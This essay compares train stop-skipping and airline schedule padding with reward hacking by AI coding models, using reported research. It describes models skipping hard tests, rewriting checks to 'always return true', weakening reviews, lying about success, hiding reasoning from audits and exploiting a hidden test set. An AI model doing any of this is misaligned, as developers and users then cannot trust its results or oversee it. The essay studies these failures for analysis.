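Padding costs airlines money, which limits how much they add. Airlines pay crews for the scheduled or the actual time, whichever is longer, so a flight that lands ten minutes early saves nothing on wages. Mayer and Sinai think this is the most likely reason schedules used to be so tight.

An airline also earns less from an aircraft that sits idle between flights. Mayer and Sinai imagine an aircraft that can complete eight trips a day on nine days out of ten. An airline that schedules only seven trips a day gives up nine flights over ten days to avoid one cancellation.

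Longer schedules lead passengers to set aside time they may not need. Zhang and colleagues estimate that schedule increases on the routes they studied added 341 million passenger-hours of published travel time between 1997 and 2017, assuming 99 people on each flight. Padding accounts for only part of that total, because actual journeys also became slower.

*It's not simply luck* (Manchiraju, Sohoni and Deshpande, 2023) used 11 years of US data to compare padding with operational improvements and changes to the route network. Operational improvements, such as quicker boarding and fewer delays at the gate, raised punctuality most, followed by padding and then network changes, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *How to make flights more punctual* (2023). Sohoni nonetheless says padding may be "a necessary evil" for airlines that want to keep up their punctuality scores.

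### A measure that padding cannot improve

In their paper on network effects, Mayer and Sinai avoid the schedule problem by measuring excess travel time, which is the time from a flight's scheduled departure to its actual arrival, minus the shortest time that any flight on that route took in the same month. Publishing a later arrival time does not change the result. If the fastest trip on the invented route takes 125 minutes, the average excess is 20 minutes whether the airline publishes a flight time of 142 or 150 minutes. In their data for 1988 to 2000, the average excess was about 30 minutes, of which nearly 10 came from leaving the gate late.

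Rupp objects that passengers do not judge delays by excess travel time. Suppose dinner is at six, and the drive takes 45 minutes in weekday traffic but 15 at the weekend. A guest who allows 45 minutes on a weekday and arrives at six is on time, but would be half an hour late if measured by excess travel time. For the 8 a.m. flights from Boston, the delay is one minute when measured against the schedule and 34 minutes when measured as excess travel time.

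He also argues that the monthly minimum is an outlier that may result more from a strong tailwind or a faster aircraft than from clear skies. Between Greenville, North Carolina, and Charlotte, for example, US Airways' jet took 59 minutes and its propeller aircraft 76. This problem is easier to fix, by using the average of the fastest tenth of flights instead of the single fastest. When Mayer and Sinai did this, their estimated effects shrank by only about 10%.

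The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Mayer and Sinai found less excess travel time at airports where a few airlines run most of the flights, while Rupp found longer arrival and departure delays at such airports. A passenger on a padded flight can arrive on time after a slow journey. A regulator that published both excess travel time and delay against the schedule could distinguish padding from faster journeys, because padding improves only the delay figure, while a faster journey improves both.

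## How far the two cases match specification gaming in AI systems

Stop-skipping and schedule padding are not standard examples in writing about AI. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, instead uses the example of a Soviet factory that was judged on how many shoes it made and began making tiny shoes so that it could make more. Most cases in lists of specification gaming come from AI itself, such as the 2016 boat-racing program that circled to pick up bonus items instead of finishing the race.

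*How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, a strategy+business review of Jerry Muller's book *The Tyranny of Metrics*, lists several common ways to game a measure, including lowering the standard and "creaming", which means excluding cases that would lower the numbers. Stop-skipping can be a form of creaming, schedule padding lowers the standard, and AI models that write software do both.

### Skipped tests and skipped stops

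AI companies train and grade coding models with the same automated tests that programmers use to check software, so a model can raise its score by interfering with the tests. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often a model gamed one task under different instructions. The task involved a script for speeding up the training of other AI models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

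| Instruction added to the task | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The round percentages suggest that METR ran each version only a few times, so the differences between instructions may be due to chance. But no instruction brought the rate below 70%.

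These figures cover every kind of reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind closest to stop-skipping, in which a model always marks difficult tests "skip". Testing software normally reports a skipped test as neither passed nor failed. If eight of ten tests pass and the model skips the other two, the report shows eight passes and no failures, although the code is no better. A grader can remove this advantage by counting skipped tests as failures, just as Britain's PPM counts a train that misses a stop as a failure.

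Models also skip the work itself. Rogero quotes reasoning, published in 2025, that an OpenAI model wrote during training when its program kept running out of time. According to this reasoning, the tests only started the program and checked what it returned, so the program should skip the real work and report success when the input was empty. A late train that skips stations also saves time by leaving out part of its service. The model gains more, because its skipped work counts as a pass, while a missed stop is only left out of Time to 3.

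### Rewritten tests and padded schedules

Schedule padding corresponds to a model changing what counts as success. If a test requires a program to finish within two seconds and the program takes three, a model can pass the test by raising the limit to four seconds, without making the program faster. An airline similarly improves its on-time rate by publishing a longer flight time.

Another OpenAI model in the same 2025 research planned to make a verification function "always return true", so that any result would pass. This resembles an airline publishing a ten-hour flight time for a two-hour flight, which is much more padding than real airlines add.

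The research group Transluce looked for similar behaviour in records of real coding sessions in August 2026. According to Rogero, it often found models weakening the monitoring or review of their work and lying about whether they had succeeded. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. Weakening a review resembles padding, but lying about success does not, because an airline that pads its schedule still reports its true arrival times.

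Airlines are also allowed to set their own schedules, whereas a model that edits someone else's test usually has no permission to do so. The closest match to padding is therefore a model that writes easy tests when a user asks it to write both a program and its tests.

Much recent cheating by AI models is more like copying a classmate's homework than like skipping stops or padding schedules. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

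*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits. Rewriting tests belongs to the level at which a model tampers with its environment. At other levels, models write long or flattering answers, invent reasoning to support a guess, or exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge. These behaviors have no obvious parallel in train and flight times.

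### A habit or a pursuit of approval

A model that skips hard tests may have a habit that training happened to reward, or it may be working out what its grader will score highly, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. If the tests change, the habit may stop earning reward, but a reward-seeking model can look for another loophole.

Observing behaviour is often not enough to tell a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, because the two act alike when the grader rewards what the developer intended. The allegations against Deutsche Bahn raise the same difficulty. With an AI model, researchers can test the motive by changing what the model believes about its grader.

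In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had an AI model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In one version of that world, OpenAI's automated grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then trained one copy of a model on each version's documents.

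The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the models could not simply imitate an example. It also mattered that the grader's preferences conflicted with another party's, because a model that is told only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

The measurement is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses that style when the grader prefers the opposite)

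A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

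Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

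Late in training, the model's honesty on this task depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The method has some weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a known party, in three of four evaluations it failed to identify the one trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not worked well. The gap also grew unevenly, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The o3 versions they tested were not the released product.

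The results suggest that accident and pursuit of approval can both be part of the explanation. OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, and a tendency to follow the grader grew during that training. The method cannot show whether the model pursued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Reward hacking does not always come with strong reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues found that the training raised the average grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly resembling a drive to score well.

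In the British railway interviews, the company that kept late trains running to protect its cancellations figure was responding to the measure. But control room staff who knew little about the contracts may have made decisions that happened to help the score.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

Skipping stops and padding schedules are examples of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law when they are done to raise a score, because the operator's aim differs from the regulator's. Luck, the main factor in the regressional variant, plays little part in a decision to skip a stop. If a controller skips stops only to get trains back on schedule, none of the variants fits well. The score may still be misleading, but only because it was a poor measure to begin with.

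The evidence of motive is weaker for padding, because Zhang and colleagues inferred it from schedules. If a regulator ordered longer schedules hoping to improve service, that would be the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because longer schedules would raise the score without affecting the service it was supposed to indicate.

Which variant of Goodhart's law applies to an AI model depends on why the model games the measure. If it does so from a habit rewarded in training, it may have no goal of its own. This is the extremal variant, because training has optimised for high scores until passing tests no longer indicates good code. A reward-seeking model fits the adversarial variant, which Synthesis AI describes as arising when a second optimiser strategically cooperates or competes with ours. Deliberate stop-skipping and padding are therefore better examples of reward-seeking than of a habit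 learned in training.

### When harder optimisation does harm

Pushing harder on a flawed measure may simply stop helping, or it may undo earlier gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. They write

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. Someone picks the candidates with the highest *M*, and optimising harder means picking from a smaller top fraction. The table gives three of their results, which assume that the error is independent of the goal.

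| Distribution of the error | Average value of the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a normally distributed goal | Keeps rising, though *M* slowly becomes less informative |
| Exponential, with a goal between 0 and 1 | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law, with a goal between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to where it started |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. If errors follow a power law, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The very highest scores then go mostly to candidates with huge errors, whatever their quality, and even a close correlation between measure and goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

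Optimizing a measure can do more harm if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers had underestimated how addictive its content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 settings. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539.

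*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a study that found a similar rise and fall in a language model trained against an imperfect reward model and judged by a better one. True performance first improved and then declined, though the decline was less steep when the imperfect reward model was larger or had more training data.

Padding fits neither form neatly. Suppose the goal is a short journey and the measure is how early a flight arrives. If the flight takes *t* minutes and the airline publishes a journey time of *T* minutes, the goal is −*t*, the measure is *T* − *t*, and the error is *T*. The airline chooses *T* with the usual journey time in mind, so the independence assumption fails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory without that assumption.

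In practice, padding looks more like the weak form. A longer schedule raises the score and leaves the journey unchanged, but the score cannot exceed 100%, and crew costs discourage extreme schedules. If the goal also includes the time passengers set aside, each unnecessary minute does a little harm without causing a sudden collapse.

Stop-skipping could come closer to the strong form if the rules ignored missed stops. An operator could then keep raising its score by stranding more passengers. On real railways, penalties for cancellations discourage this.

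### Where the comparison breaks down

The people who run railways and airlines know what the service is for, whereas a simple learning program that finds a loophole has no representation of what its designer wanted. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that "reward hacking" usually refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, not to systems that mix people and algorithms.

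This difference is smaller for recent models. In METR's test, the model cheated even after reading an instruction not to. Rogero also cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model can evidently describe a rule and still break it, but this does not show that it understands or chooses as a manager does.

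A bigger problem for the analogy is that there can be legitimate reasons to skip stops or pad schedules. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced a widely used list of cases, reserves the term for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Much stop-skipping and padding would not qualify, because both can serve passengers. Programmers also have good reasons to skip some tests, such as broken ones, but no comparable reason justifies a model making every test result a pass.

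Passengers notice when a train skips their station, and some complain. A model's shortcut can stay hidden for much longer. In 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, according to Rogero, and OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. Schedule padding is closer to this case than stop-skipping is, because few passengers would notice an extra eight minutes in a schedule.

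AI models can also find new loopholes faster than regulators can close old ones. After the crash, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the models found another way to use the same system to communicate. Britain's dispute over trains withdrawn the night before lasted more than a year. Speed can help developers too. While a regulator cannot rerun a year of train services, developers can correct a grader and repeat the training.

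Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Nothing in the railway or airline evidence suggests that skipping stops or padding schedules similarly makes staff more dishonest in general.

### Remedies and their limits

Using several measures makes gaming harder when a trick that improves one score worsens another. Stop-skipping, for example, can improve Time to 3 but makes a train fail PPM. AI developers can similarly reduce cheating, though not end it, by penalising suspicious actions as well as rewarding passed tests. But different measures may miss the same thing. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score, and adding another evaluator with the same weakness would not help.

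Audits can catch gaming that the scores don't show. *Airline Scheduling* (1990), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), examined whether airlines had lengthened their schedules in response to the new reporting rule. It also examined whether officials checked that flights left out of the data for mechanical problems had really had such problems. AI developers can audit a model's actions and its written reasoning, often with the help of another AI model. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that if developers also penalise the model in training for what the audit finds, it can learn to hide its reasoning and continue cheating.

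A reward-seeking model also makes audits harder, because it may behave well whenever it expects someone to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about the grader. They recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

It also helps to judge a party by outcomes it cannot set, such as excess travel time for airlines. For coding models, developers can use hidden tests, which the model can neither see nor edit, but these work only if they stay hidden. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test set. METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of the model's abilities.

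AI developers can use "inoculation prompting", a remedy with no close equivalent in transport, in which they tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Exploiting a loophole then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn broader dishonesty, and developers can still see where their tests are weak. Rogero reports that researchers poorly understand why the technique works and have found gaps in it, and that its developers recommend combining it with other safeguards.
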